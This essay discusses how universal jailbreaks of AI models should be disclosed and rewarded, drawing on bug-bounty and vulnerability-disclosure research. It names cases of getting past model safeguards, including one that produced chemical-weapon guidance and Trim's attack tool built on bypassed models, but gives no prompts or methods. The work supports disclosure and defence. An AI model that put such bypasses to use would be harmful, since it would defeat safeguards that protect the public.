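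In this study, the main benefit of full disclosure is that attacks end sooner. That benefit would probably be smaller for a bypass. With software, thousands of firms have to hear about a flaw before they can protect themselves. With a hosted model, only the vendor has to act, so a public announcement helps only if the vendor would otherwise have delayed.

In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) studied flaws that attackers were using before anyone had disclosed them. They used records from 11 million Windows computers running Symantec's security software. They identified malicious files that exploited known flaws, then searched the download records for any that had appeared before the flaw became public.

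They found 18 such flaws, including 11 that nobody had previously known were attacked before disclosure. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and for 15 of the flaws they reached fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the volume of attacks grew by a factor of up to 100,000. That figure is based on the number of distinct malicious files, some of which may be repackaged copies, although Bilge and Dumitras doubt that copies explain the whole increase.

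The study's method could not detect attacks that involved no executable file, and it missed about eight known cases a year. It also started from flaws that attackers had exploited, so it cannot show what share of secret flaws attackers use. Still, the study suggests that a few attackers may quietly use a secret flaw for months, and that many more join in once it is public. For a bypass that helps with fraud, the increase in attackers after publication would be the bigger concern. For one that helps with biological weapons, even a few capable users could be disastrous, so keeping it secret would not be enough without a quick fix.

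Newer figures suggest attackers now move earlier. Critical Start's *Understanding and Defending Against Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* reports that exploitation begins, on average, seven days before a flaw becomes public. This weakens the case for long secrecy, but that average covers only the first attack. Publication could still multiply the number of attackers, as it did in Bilge and Dumitras's data.

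None of this research separates the six levels of detail, so a two-line notice and a complete working exploit both count as publication. Arora and colleagues did record whether exploit code was available, but their estimate of its effect was too imprecise to be useful. The studies therefore support caution about publishing everything before a fix, but provide little evidence on whether a short notice does harm.

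### What finders of AI bypasses have released

Finders who told vendors first have later published different amounts of detail. Barton-Cooper reported a bypass to SpaceXAI and received only an automated reply. Ten months later, he and Gleave named the company in an article and said that the bypass was universal and had produced guidance on a chemical weapon. They left out the prompts and the method. They also wrote that one of them had found tens to hundreds of universal bypasses in two of four frontier models, but they did not name the models. Withholding the names protects the two vendors' users from copycats, but it also prevents customers from avoiding the weaker models.

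The UK AI Security Institute found a universal bypass of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI says it fixed the problem and that outside testers confirmed the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber bypass. But the Institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. The public therefore knew how long the bypass took to find, but had to rely on OpenAI's account of the fix. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it disclosed in the system card, which describes the model's safety tests, that the Institute had again found universal cyber bypasses, often within hours.

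In 2025, Michael Fire and Lior Rokach of Ben-Gurion University warned the developers of leading models about a universal bypass. Some developers did not reply, and others said that bypasses fell outside their bug bounties, Landymore reports in *It’s Still Ludicrously Easy to Jailbreak the Strongest AI Models*. The technique had been known for more than seven months and still worked on many of the models. CERT/CC's 2025 note, published after up to 50 days of private notice, went further than most by naming every affected service.

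Other finders publish immediately. Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025) reports that the pseudonymous Pliny the Liberator announced a bypass of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models on X on 6 August 2025. OpenAI had just opened a $500,000 challenge for reporting new risks in those models. But reporting privately would have protected few people, because users had already downloaded the models.

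On 24 July 2026 Pliny took the opposite approach, announcing a bypass that supposedly worked on all major models but declining to publish it. If the bypass works as claimed, withholding it kept a powerful tool away from attackers. But unless someone else tests it, outsiders can't tell whether the claim is exaggerated, and the announcement brings attention either way.

Withholding a bypass from the public also does little good unless the affected vendors receive it. A coordinator could have tested the bypass, passed it to the vendors and publicly confirmed how many models it worked on, without releasing anything an attacker could use.

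### The case for publishing more

Supporters of fuller publication argue that secrecy protects weak products. A company choosing between two models cannot easily find out which has the better safeguards, and a vendor whose failures stay private has less reason to spend money on safeguards. In the dispute over GPT-5.5, even a government tester was unable to confirm a fix.

Secrecy also makes it harder to check research. If a team reports that a bypass works on eight models but shares neither the prompts nor its test procedure, nobody else can tell whether the answers were accurate or the team defined success too loosely. Researchers studying why some bypasses transfer also need actual examples.

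Publicity doesn't always lead to a fix, however. The technique in the Ben-Gurion case still worked after seven months, and the finder interviewed by iGuRu.gr says that a bypass CERT/CC described publicly in 2025 also still worked. Supporters of openness can reply that nobody would have known about these failures without publication. That is a good argument for publishing the results of repeated tests, but a weaker one for publishing prompts, since a lack of prompts was evidently not what prevented a fix.

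### The case for holding back

The strongest objection to publication is that vendors can't completely fix some bypasses. A deadline makes sense for software because a patch usually makes the published details less useful over time. But a bypass that exploits something basic about how models work may be just as dangerous a year after the embargo ends, and more dangerous if models have become more capable.

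Security researchers sometimes publish flaws that nobody can patch. In June 2026 a group called Paradigm Shift released usbliter8, an exploit for a hardware flaw in iPhones that software updates can't remove, according to TechSpot's *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years targets chips* (2026). The following month a judge ordered the exploit taken offline, as Chawake (2026) reported in *usbliter8 lawsuit forces ‘unpatchable’ iPhone hack offline*. The lawsuit was about stolen trade secrets, not the danger to iPhone owners, and the order could not erase copies people had already made.

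The iPhone case is only a partial precedent. Owners who learn about the flaw can protect themselves by replacing the phone. If someone uses a bypass to plan an attack, the likely victims have no comparable precaution, even if they have read about the method. Publishing an unfixable bypass therefore does similar harm to publishing the iPhone flaw, with less benefit.

Open-weight models are a less convincing reason for permanent secrecy, because a published bypass adds little to what people can already do with them. Publication should depend on how well hosted models resist any variants that attackers develop by practising on an open-weight model.

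### Testing a staged release

A compromise would be to announce the bypass promptly, release the method later and put the prompts in a sealed deposit for qualified researchers. For example, a coordinator could follow this timetable:

- **Within two weeks of the report:** say that a bypass exists, how severe it is, roughly what kind of harm it concerns and how many vendors it affects.
- **After the deadline for fixes:** name the vendors and publish test results from before and after their fixes, unless this would direct attackers to a dangerous model that is still exposed.
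- **At the end of the embargo:** describe the general class, if the fixes also stop simple variants.
- **After a further test:** describe the method.

For the further test, the coordinator could ask several experts who had never seen the bypass to rebuild it on the fixed models, using a draft description, within, say, 20 hours. A second group would attempt the same task with only the public notice. If the experts with the draft succeeded much more often, the coordinator would remove details or delay publication. If both groups did equally well, keeping the draft secret would protect little. Small groups would give only a rough answer, but that would be better than relying on the vendor's and the finder's opinions.

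The control group matters because experts can often find a bypass on their own, as they did for GPT-5.5 in six hours. Without a comparison, a coordinator might blame its description for a success that would have happened anyway.

The sealed deposit would let outsiders check claims without making the prompts public. It would be safest if most researchers never received the prompts. They could instead ask the coordinator a question, such as whether a bypass still works on a new model, and the coordinator would run the test and report the success rate. Researchers who needed to study the wording could apply for direct access.

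This would greatly reduce the risk of a leak. If each person with a copy has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 22% a year with 50 people (1 − 0.995⁵⁰) and about 2.5% with five. Harmful outputs should stay out of the deposit unless a grader needs them, since most researchers can work with a score for how accurate and dangerous each output is.

A finder who worries that someone else will take the credit while the prompts are sealed could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file of prompts. The code doesn't reveal the file, but anyone who later receives the file can check that it matches. Pliny could have used a hash to prove possession of a particular set of prompts on 24 July, though only a test could show that the prompts worked.

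Staged release would work best for a bypass that every hosted vendor can fix. Customers would learn about the problem early, and researchers would get the method within a few months. If a vendor ignored the report, the coordinator could still publish the vendor's name and test results, which would put some pressure on the vendor without giving attackers the prompts.

When no complete fix exists, the method might stay sealed for years. The coordinator could review the decision to seal it every six months and publish new success rates each time, so that vendors could not use secrecy to hide a lack of progress. Independent researchers still could not study the method freely, and some would reasonably object. Giving more of them access to the deposit would help, but only if vendors could not veto who qualified. Otherwise, a vendor could exclude its most persistent critics, who are the most likely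 to notice that a fix has failed.

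## What bounties and brokers have achieved in software

Embargoes and staged releases help only if someone finds a bypass and reports it. Money can affect how many people look for flaws, which flaws they look for and whom they tell. Software vendors have long paid outsiders who report flaws, and researchers have measured some of these effects.

### What vendors get for their money

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of bounties for two web browsers. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws in Chrome, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 in Firefox. Bounty hunters found 28% of the patched flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's.

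Network Computing reported that rewards cost an average of $485 a day for Chrome and $658 a day for Firefox, while the researchers estimated that one browser security developer cost about $500 a day. Each vendor therefore got about a quarter of its patched flaws for roughly the cost of one employee. This comparison leaves out the wages of the staff who read and check reports, a cost that has since become much more important.

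Firefox paid fixed rewards, while Chrome usually paid little but occasionally paid a lot. Chrome got more than twice as many flaws for about the same money, and the chance of a big prize may have helped by attracting people. But two programmes are too few to separate the effect of the rewards from that of the software. Firefox had far more critical flaws, for example, which Finifter and his co-authors attribute to its architecture.

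A bounty usually brings in the most flaws soon after it opens. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow*, studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne and found that the rate of discovery fell roughly in proportion to 1/*t*^0.4, where *t* is the time since launch. At that rate, a programme receives about 40% as many flaws in its tenth week as in its first, and about 21% as many after a year. This is an average, and some programmes differed. Twitter's, for example, kept receiving flaws at an almost constant rate.

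Maillart and colleagues explain the decline by looking at what a finder can expect to earn next:

Expected payoff = chance of finding another flaw × reward for it

Each find leaves fewer flaws of the kind that person is good at spotting, so the next find is less likely. Later flaws pay more on average, but not enough to compensate. In an invented example where each find makes the next 30% less likely and 20% better paid, the expected payoff falls by 16% each time (0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84). Finders therefore do better by moving to a new programme. The vendor benefits from a steady supply of new people because each brings different skills. In the HackerOne data, the number of flaws found rose more than proportionally with the number of people taking part.

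It is less certain that new programmes take finders away from old ones. Kiran Sridhar's thesis, *Hacking for Good*, found that they did, but the later journal article based on the same research found no significant effect.

### How finders respond to a higher price

*Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) used HackerOne's data to estimate how much higher rewards increase the number of reports. The median elasticity, which is the percentage change in reports divided by the percentage change in rewards, was between 0.1 and 0.2, so doubling the rewards would bring only 10% to 20% more reports. The effect is hard to estimate because a company may raise its rewards when it receives fewer reports, which makes high rewards look ineffective. The paper used instrumental variables, a statistical method that tries to isolate the effect of price from such influences. Ng worked for HackerOne, which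 sells bounty services, but a finding that higher rewards achieve little would not obviously help the company's sales.

In July 2024 Google raised the top reward in its main bounty from $31,337 to $101,010 but left rewards for its least important products unchanged. This allowed a closer look at which reports are affected by price. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it, using 957 flaws reported by 487 finders. It also tracked two other Google bounties whose rewards had not changed.

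The total number of flaws rose by about 13 a month, or 37%. A test for a sudden jump in July was inconclusive, so other causes may explain part of the increase. The results for valuable flaws, which fall into three overlapping groups, were more striking.

| Type of flaw | Extra flaws a month | Elasticity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| In products where a flaw would have global impact | 3.0 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |
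| High or critical severity | 5.5 | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |
| Exceptionally good reports | 3.2 | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |

The two comparison programmes had no significant change in any of these groups. The elasticity for flaws with global impact is very imprecise, but even the low end of its range is more than ten times Sridhar and Ng's estimate. The figure for severe flaws is close to theirs. Price seems to have had most effect on where skilled people looked and how much work they put into a report.

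The extra flaws cost Google roughly $17,000 each. Its average reward for a severe flaw rose from $2,292 to $7,558, and the number it received rose from 9.9 to 15.3 a month, so its monthly spending on these flaws rose by about $93,000. The cost of each extra flaw was more than twice the new average reward because Google also paid the higher rate for flaws that people would have reported anyway.

The number of new finders each month hardly changed, but a few newcomers were unusually productive, and returning finders found more of the valuable flaws. Wang and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of finder. Professionals work where the pay is best, so higher rewards mostly affect them. Others come across a flaw in ordinary use and report it if the reward is worth the trouble.

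Some of the productive newcomers may have come from other companies' bounty programs. Google's data can't show whether they did, but if many did, part of Google's gain was a loss for its competitors. An AI vendor that raised its reward might similarly draw finders away from other vendors' models without increasing the total amount of searching.

### What finders want

Finders care about more than pay, which may be why most of them respond weakly to a higher price. For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (2023), Akgul and colleagues asked 56 finders what mattered to them, had 159 rate the answers and interviewed 24. Pay and the chance to learn were the most important benefits. Reputation was among the least important, though bounty platforms publish rankings to encourage finders to seek it. The biggest difficulties involved communication,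 especially unresponsive companies and disputes over reports. The study covered only people who were already hunting for flaws, so it doesn't show what would persuade others to start.

Few people make a living from bounties. The typical recipient in the two browser programmes had earned one reward. A later HackerOne survey of nearly 1,700 finders, described in Dark Reading's *You Break It, They Buy It*, found that bounties were becoming financially significant for many of them. HackerOne had an interest in that conclusion, but both findings could be true if a minority of finders earns most of the money. Ellis and Stevens, in *Bounty Everything* (2022), compare the work to other gig labour because finders risk earning nothing for weeks of work.

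Most bounties pay only the first person to report a flaw, although a few have made exceptions for later reports that added information or prompted the vendor to act. The second finder has done the same work but usually has to take the vendor's word that someone else reported the flaw first, because the earlier report is confidential. A coordinator that recorded the time of each report could confirm this without revealing the earlier report's contents.

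Fixing slow replies and disputed grades costs a vendor less than raising rewards, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave have experienced both problems with AI vendors. People who find software flaws do at least usually get public credit once the vendor has fixed them. The biology bounties' NDAs can prevent that, and can also keep other people from learning from the work. If finders respond as weakly to the size of the reward as Sridhar and Ng found, letting them publish a safe account of their work might attract more of them than a modest increase in the prize.

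### What brokers do

Some brokers buy flaws for defence. The Zero Day Initiative, for example, pays the finder, reports the flaw to the vendor and protects its owner's customers until a patch is ready. Other brokers sell to governments that want to break into phones and computers.

*Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, 2012) used two years of security alerts to compare flaws disclosed through defensive brokers with other flaws. Disclosure through these brokers was associated with slower-spreading attacks, a lower risk of attack and fewer attempts overall. This is encouraging, but brokers choose which flaws to buy, and those flaws may differ from the rest. The result also can't show whether brokers that sell to governments reduce attacks, since their customers may be the attackers.

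Even a defensive broker can do harm if it tries to maximise profit. Kannan and Telang's *Market for Software Vulnerabilities? Think Again* (2005) models a firm that pays finders and sells early protection to subscribers. Subscriptions are worth more when non-subscribers are in danger, so the firm gains by letting details leak to attackers. Without regulation, this market almost always leaves society worse off than a body like CERT/CC that pays finders nothing. If the firm can't leak, the market does better, but a publicly funded body that pays finders does better still. A company that sold AI vendors early warnings of bypasses would have the same incentive to leak, since an attack on a non-subscriber would help it sell subscriptions.

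Brokers that sell to governments advertise much higher prices than vendors do. The table compares the rewards that Google and Apple offer with prices that the broker Crowdfense advertised in April 2024.

| Target | Vendor's top reward | Crowdfense's advertised price |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone | $2 million | $5 million to $7 million |
| Android phone | $1.5 million | Up to $5 million |
| Chrome browser | $250,000, plus possible bonuses | Up to $3 million |

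Apple's figure comes from Garland (2026), *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, and the Chrome figure comes from SecurityWeek. According to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M*, Google's phone reward is for taking over a Pixel phone without any action by its owner and keeping control of its security chip. The same attack without lasting control earns half as much.

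These are list prices, and the public rarely learns what a broker paid. A broker wants a reliable attack, often with exclusive rights, and may pay in instalments that stop if the vendor fixes the flaw. A vendor may pay for much less than a reliable attack, such as evidence that a flaw exists. The gap in the table therefore overstates what a typical finder gives up by going to the vendor. It still suggests that a vendor would struggle to outbid a government for the most powerful attacks.

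HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, which describes a model of this market built with researchers from MIT and Harvard, concludes that price is only one of several influences. It suggests that rewarding better tools for finding flaws would reduce the stock available to attackers more efficiently than outbidding other buyers. RAND's low estimate of rediscovery is a reason for caution, because if defenders seldom find the flaws in a private stock, their tools would have to search far more thoroughly to make much difference.

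AI tools now search for security flaws far more thoroughly. The two Chrome releases before Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) fixed 1,072 flaws, more than the previous 23 releases combined. Nobody outside the broker market knows how many of those flaws were already for sale.

There is very little public evidence of a comparable market in AI bypasses. The case of Trim, the hacker who built a commercial attack tool on bypassed Claude models, shows that people will pay for what a bypass makes possible. But Trim was selling a finished tool, which is weak evidence of what a broker would pay for the technique. Governments probably want a bypass less than a way into a phone. They usually buy phone attacks to spy on people, whereas a bypass gives them only a model's help, which they may be able to get from an open-weight model or by agreement with a vendor.

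A bypass of a hosted model also has poor resale value. Each buyer has to send requests through the vendor's servers, where staff may notice them, and one new classifier can make every buyer's copy worthless. A transferable bypass is a safer purchase because it may still work elsewhere after one vendor has blocked it, which is a reason to warn all the affected vendors at the same time.

### The flood of reports in 2026

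Finders once had to spend time on every report, which limited how many they could send. AI tools have removed much of that limit. The effect on curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on phones, cars and many other devices, is unusually well documented.

Curl ended its bounty in January 2026 because people were reporting invented flaws. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's notice, which said that rewards gave people "too strong incentives" to make up problems in bad faith. LWN reports that Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had already tried other remedies. He used a form to ask people whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. Bans failed because people could open new accounts, but public shaming helped a little.

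After curl's rewards ended, the number of reports went up. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, April 2026) put the recent rate at about double that of 2025. Quality had also improved, with 15% to 16% of reports describing real vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as in 2024. *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) reported that by late May curl was receiving more than one report a day. At that share, curl would receive roughly one report of a real vulnerability a week, with five or six other reports to read for each one.

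The reports may have improved for reasons other than the loss of the reward, since AI tools were getting better at the same time and curl had also moved its reporting to GitHub and then back to HackerOne. The case does show that plenty of people will report flaws without payment when finding them takes little effort.

Good reports can overwhelm a small project too. Curl closed its reporting channels from 1 July to 3 August, according to Feedbagel's *curl project pauses vulnerability reporting for July 2026*. In a weekly update on 14 August, Stenberg wrote that the rate of reports was still fairly low. Even so, curl's October release was due to fix 22 vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026).

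Larger programmes have also cut back. The Internet Bug Bounty, which funded rewards for many open-source projects, stopped accepting reports in late March. HackerOne, which runs it, said the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had shifted, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, stopped paying rewards and now ignores reports that no one has checked by hand, according to heise online's *Due to AI*.

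In March, before it paused part of its open-source bounty, Google began asking for stronger proof of some flaws and stopped paying for some minor ones. In the statement quoted by CSO Online (2026), Google asks only for better proof, although CSO Online called the change a ban on AI-generated reports. Some of the reports Google received described impossible attacks, while others identified real coding mistakes in places where they did no harm, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*.

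The new rules weren't enough, and on 1 October Google stopped taking reports of flaws in its open-source products, saying that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid. The bounty had paid between $100 and $31,337 per flaw, according to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026). Google still accepts reports about the security of its software supply chain and expects to announce a new format in early 2027.

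The flood of reports includes many serious flaws. In June 2026, 21 organisations reported about 1,500 high-severity and critical vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record, according to an Epoch AI count in The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs*. A vendor that rejected every AI-assisted report would miss some of these flaws.

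The staff time needed to find each valid report depends heavily on the share of reports that are valid. Google says its Chrome team used to spend 5 to 30 minutes, sometimes more, on each report. At that rate, if 15% of reports are valid, staff spend between half an hour and a little over three hours for each valid one. If only 1% are valid, they spend 8 to 50 hours, and that time may cost more than the reward.

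### Keeping weak reports out

Someone who sends a careless report loses almost nothing, but the vendor has to pay someone to read it. Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags described this problem in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (2016), long before AI made it acute. Most remedies either give senders more to lose from a weak report or limit who can send one.

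In July GitHub (2026) did both when it split its bounty in two.

| Severity | Public programme | Invited finders |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

A finder can qualify for GitHub's higher rates by reporting one critical-severity flaw, two high, four medium or seven low. People without a good enough record on HackerOne can submit up to four reports to establish one. GitHub had earlier started requiring a working demonstration of every flaw and giving branded merchandise instead of cash for minor ones. It accepts AI-assisted reports as long as the finder has checked them.

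The design fits the Google study well because it puts most of the money where skilled finders will notice it. It also lets newcomers join, which a purely private programme doesn't. GitHub has not published results, so it is not yet clear whether the split has led to fewer weak reports or driven away good finders who didn't want to start at the lower rates.

A refundable deposit would work differently. Suppose a finder pays a deposit *d* with each report and loses it if the report is invalid. The reward is *R*, the chance that the report is valid is *p*, and an AI tool writes it for almost nothing. Sending it is worthwhile only if

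*p* × *R* > (1 − *p*) × *d*, which means *p* > *d* ÷ (*R* + *d*)

Without a deposit, any chance of a reward makes a report worth sending. With a $5,000 reward, a $100 deposit discourages reports that have less than a 2% chance of being valid, and a $500 deposit discourages those below about 9%. With the $500 deposit, a careful finder with a 50% chance would risk losing $250 on average to gain $2,500 on average. Opening new accounts would not help a careless sender, who would have to pay the deposit each time.

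A vendor that kept the deposits on rejected reports could make money by rejecting good ones. That would be a serious problem for bypasses, because vendors and finders already disagree about what counts as success. A coordinator could instead hold the deposits, decide whether to return them and refund anyone who had made an honest mistake. But some finders couldn't afford a $500 deposit, and others would not want to make a traceable payment.

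| Remedy | Who uses it | Burden on an honest newcomer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that the flaw works | GitHub, Google for some flaws | More work before reporting | Someone still has to check the proof |
| Limit based on reputation | GitHub | Few reports at first | New accounts may get round it |
| Invitation | GitHub's higher tier, the AI biology bounties | Lower pay, or no entry at all | Misses capable people without a record |
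| Deposit | None of these programmes | Money at risk | Vendor may profit from rejections |
| Ban for invalid reports | curl | Little, unless the ban is a mistake | New accounts get round it |
| No reward | curl, Nextcloud | No pay | May lose professional finders |

Vendors can also use AI to check reports. Chrome's automated system filters out spam and duplicates, tests whether a flaw can be reproduced, rates it and sends it to the right team. Google estimates this saves developers hundreds of hours a month. A small project may not be able to build a similar system, which is a reason for vendors to share the work.

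Google has also lowered some Chrome rewards and raised its highest Android ones, and it expected total payments in 2026 to exceed the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025, according to SecurityWeek. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) interprets the change as a sign that the market is dividing, with unchecked reports becoming cheap and vendors paying a premium for reports that reduce the work of fixing a flaw. The paper also warns against treating a bounty's price as the cost of finding the flaw, since the price is only what one buyer will offer.

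### Which results apply to bypasses

The software finding most likely to apply to AI bypasses is that higher rewards for the most valuable flaws attract skilled people. Looking for bypasses also takes expertise and time, and professionals can choose between vendors. But nobody has published an estimate of how strongly people who look for bypasses respond to higher rewards. OpenAI doubled its biology prize in July, so it could help produce one by releasing the number and quality of submissions before and after. However, it also made the programme permanent that month, so even good data might not show which change mattered.

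Discovery may not slow as it does in an ordinary software bounty, because frequent model releases give finders new things to test. A vendor could take advantage of this by inviting some new finders for every release, as Maillart and colleagues' results would suggest.

The low cost of browser bounties is a poor guide to what a bypass is worth. Once Google patches a flaw in Chrome, the flaw is normally gone, so the number of patched flaws is a reasonable measure of what the money bought. An AI vendor, however, may pay for a bypass, block the reported prompts and then have to pay someone else for a variant. A more useful measure for bypasses is how much harder the model became to bypass, such as how many more hours an expert team needs after the fix.

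AI-written reports could easily flood bypass programmes too, since a model can generate and test prompts as readily as it can search code. Vendors are better placed than software projects to check these reports, because they can run the submitted prompts automatically, perhaps 100 times on each current model, and reject any that never work. OpenAI's fixed list of biology questions makes this even easier.

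Automatic tests can't settle everything, because a model may produce a long, confident answer about a pathogen that is wrong in ways only a specialist would notice. Such specialists are scarce, and a programme that sent them thousands of plausible answers would use up their time, much as reports of invented flaws used up Stenberg's. A deposit or a reputation limit would therefore be most useful after automatic tests have removed the prompts that don't work, just before a specialist has to read the answer.

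## Designing a reward for a bypass that affects several vendors

A vendor that runs its own bounty can weigh each reward against the losses the flaw would cause it. This works badly when a bypass affects several vendors. All of them benefit from the report, but each is better off if another pays, because once someone buys the report and shares it, the rest can protect their models without paying. Economists call this free-riding. If every vendor waits for another to pay, the finder may get nothing and take the bypass elsewhere. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note Anthropic's warning that a malicious researcher might sell a bypass on the black market if there are no legitimate, well-paid channels.

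### What a single vendor would pay

Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2024), in *Merchants of Vulnerabilities*, work out the best reward for one vendor acting alone. In their model, honest experts and attackers race to find a severe flaw in a newly released product, and only the first to find it gains anything. The vendor chooses the reward that maximises its profit:

Best reward = ½ × (*L* + *G* − *R*) − *C*

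*L* is the vendor's loss if an attacker finds the flaw before an honest finder does. *G* is what the attacker would gain, adjusted for how hard the search is for each side. *R* is the value of recognition to an honest finder, and *C* is a correction that grows with honest finders' search costs and shrinks as a severe flaw becomes more likely to exist.

Each extra dollar of expected loss therefore raises the best reward by 50 cents, and each dollar's worth of public credit lowers it by 50 cents. The best reward also rises if AI tools make searching easier for attackers than for honest finders.

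Gal-Or and her co-authors find that a bounty raises the vendor's expected profit whenever the vendor would choose to offer one. The vendor exchanges some of its risk of a very large loss for a smaller payment it can plan for. It also avoids the cost of surprise publication, because the bounty's rules bind finders to report privately. The calculation leaves out fixed costs, such as legal work and staff to check reports, which could make a bounty unprofitable for a small vendor.

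The model has only one vendor, so its reward doesn't account for other vendors' losses. Suppose a bypass would cost one vendor $200,000 and three others a combined $200,000. Counting all four vendors' losses would raise the best reward by $100,000 if nothing else changed. The model also leaves out harm to the public, except where it costs the vendor money. This is a theoretical result about software, but it gives a clear reason to expect that vendors acting separately will pay too little for a transferable bypass.

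### Sharing the cost among four vendors

In this example, with invented figures, a bypass works on four vendors' models, A, B, C and D. The finder will report it only for at least $150,000, which covers weeks of work and what those weeks could have earned elsewhere. A single reward of $50,000, the most OpenAI offers for a biology bypass, isn't enough, even though the vendors would together lose $400,000 if nobody reported it.

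If the vendors share the cost in proportion to their expected losses, each pays

Share = $150,000 × vendor's expected loss ÷ total expected loss of the vendors in the pool

| Vendor | Expected loss | All four pay | A withdraws | A and D withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $200,000 | $75,000 | – | – |
| B | $120,000 | $45,000 | $90,000 | $105,900 |
| C | $50,000 | $18,750 | $37,500 | $44,100 |
| D | $30,000 | $11,250 | $22,500 | – |
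| Total paid | | $150,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |

If all four vendors join the pool, each pays 37.5% of what it would otherwise lose. Equal shares of $37,500 would be simpler, but vendor D would refuse to pay that much to avoid a $30,000 loss.

If A withdraws, the other three pay 75% of their expected losses, which still leaves them better off than having no pool. A saves $75,000 and, if the others pass on the report, still avoids its $200,000 loss. D could then leave for the same reason. B and C would be paying for all four vendors, with a combined gain of only $20,000. Neither could leave without ending the pool, and if the finder needed $175,000, B and C would have no reason to continue.

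B, C and D could also free-ride on A. A could pay the whole $150,000 alone and still be $50,000 better off, so the other three might refuse to contribute and wait for A to give in. Meanwhile, the bypass would still work on all four models.

Withholding the report would punish A, but A's users are probably the ones who most need protection. It is better to settle contributions before anyone has a bypass to sell. Vendors could sign pledges that take effect only if companies with at least 90% of the expected losses join. A, B and C would then each know that the pool couldn't form without them, and only D could stay out without preventing it. This works as long as A believes the others would abandon the pool if it didn't join. A might guess, correctly, that they would still gain by starting a smaller one.

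Vendors also have a reason to understate their losses. If A claimed it would lose only $100,000, its share would fall from $75,000 to $50,000. The pool could instead base contributions on something easier to check, such as revenue from hosted models. That would be less accurate, because a vendor with excellent safeguards would pay as much as a careless competitor of the same size.

Competition law raises a different concern here than it does when vendors share technical details, because companies that jointly set the price of a report could use the arrangement to hold down finders' pay. The pool should therefore set a minimum payment that members can exceed, and let them run their own bounties.

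### Five ways to pay

Pooling is one of several ways to raise the $150,000.

| Design | What the finder gets in the example | Who can free-ride | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bounties | $200,000 if every vendor offers half its expected loss | Vendors without a bounty | Several sets of rules and possibly conflicting NDAs |
| First vendor pays | $150,000, but only from A | B, C and D | The finder has to approach the right vendor |
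| Pooled bounty | $150,000 | Any vendor that stays out | Members may leave |
| Public or philanthropic buyer | Whatever the buyer can afford | All four vendors | Vendors may spend less on their own testing |
| Reward that rises until claimed | $150,000, eventually | Depends on who funds it | A finder may wait for a higher reward |

Separate bounties look generous in the table because the example assumes that all four vendors offer one and that the finder can collect from each. Today few vendors pay for bypasses, and NDAs may prevent a finder from collecting from more than one.

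Making the first vendor pay is quick and needs no new fund. But A is the only vendor whose loss exceeds the finder's price, so B would turn away a finder who went there first. Letting the first vendor claim a share from each of the others afterwards would help if they had agreed to this beforehand. Without an agreement, A would be trying to collect money for something the others already had.

If a public or philanthropic buyer pays the reward, vendors don't have to agree on how to share it. The closest existing example is Mozilla's bounty program, 0DIN. Under the terms that 0DIN (2026) updated in October, it buys the report without requiring vendors to contribute, sends each affected vendor an overview and gives the full details to vendors that ask for them. Of the 31 disclosures on a 0DIN summary page, 29 are labeled "Multiple Model", though some of these may involve several models from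 one vendor.

0DIN's prices are far below what the finder in the example needs, although its general terms would allow up to $5,000 for a bypass graded high. A government could afford much more, and has a good reason to pay, since many of the people at risk are not the vendors' customers. But taxpayers would then be covering part of the cost of making commercial products safe. A levy on vendors could recover the money and would stop any of them from free-riding, but it would require legislation.

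Economists have also proposed using markets to find the right price. In 2002 Stuart Schechter suggested that a vendor start with a low reward and raise it until somebody reports a flaw. The final reward is roughly what it costs to find a flaw, so customers can also use it to help judge the product's security. In 2004 Andy Ozment showed that this process amounts to an auction, and used auction theory to make it more efficient and harder to manipulate.

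In the example, the reward could start at $50,000 and rise to $150,000 without anyone having to know the finder's price. But a finder who already has a bypass might wait for a bigger reward. If there is a 2% chance each week that someone else will report the bypass first, waiting pays whenever the reward rises by more than about 2% a week. At 2% a week, the reward would take about a year to reach $150,000. A faster rise would reach the finder's price sooner, but would encourage finders to delay reporting.

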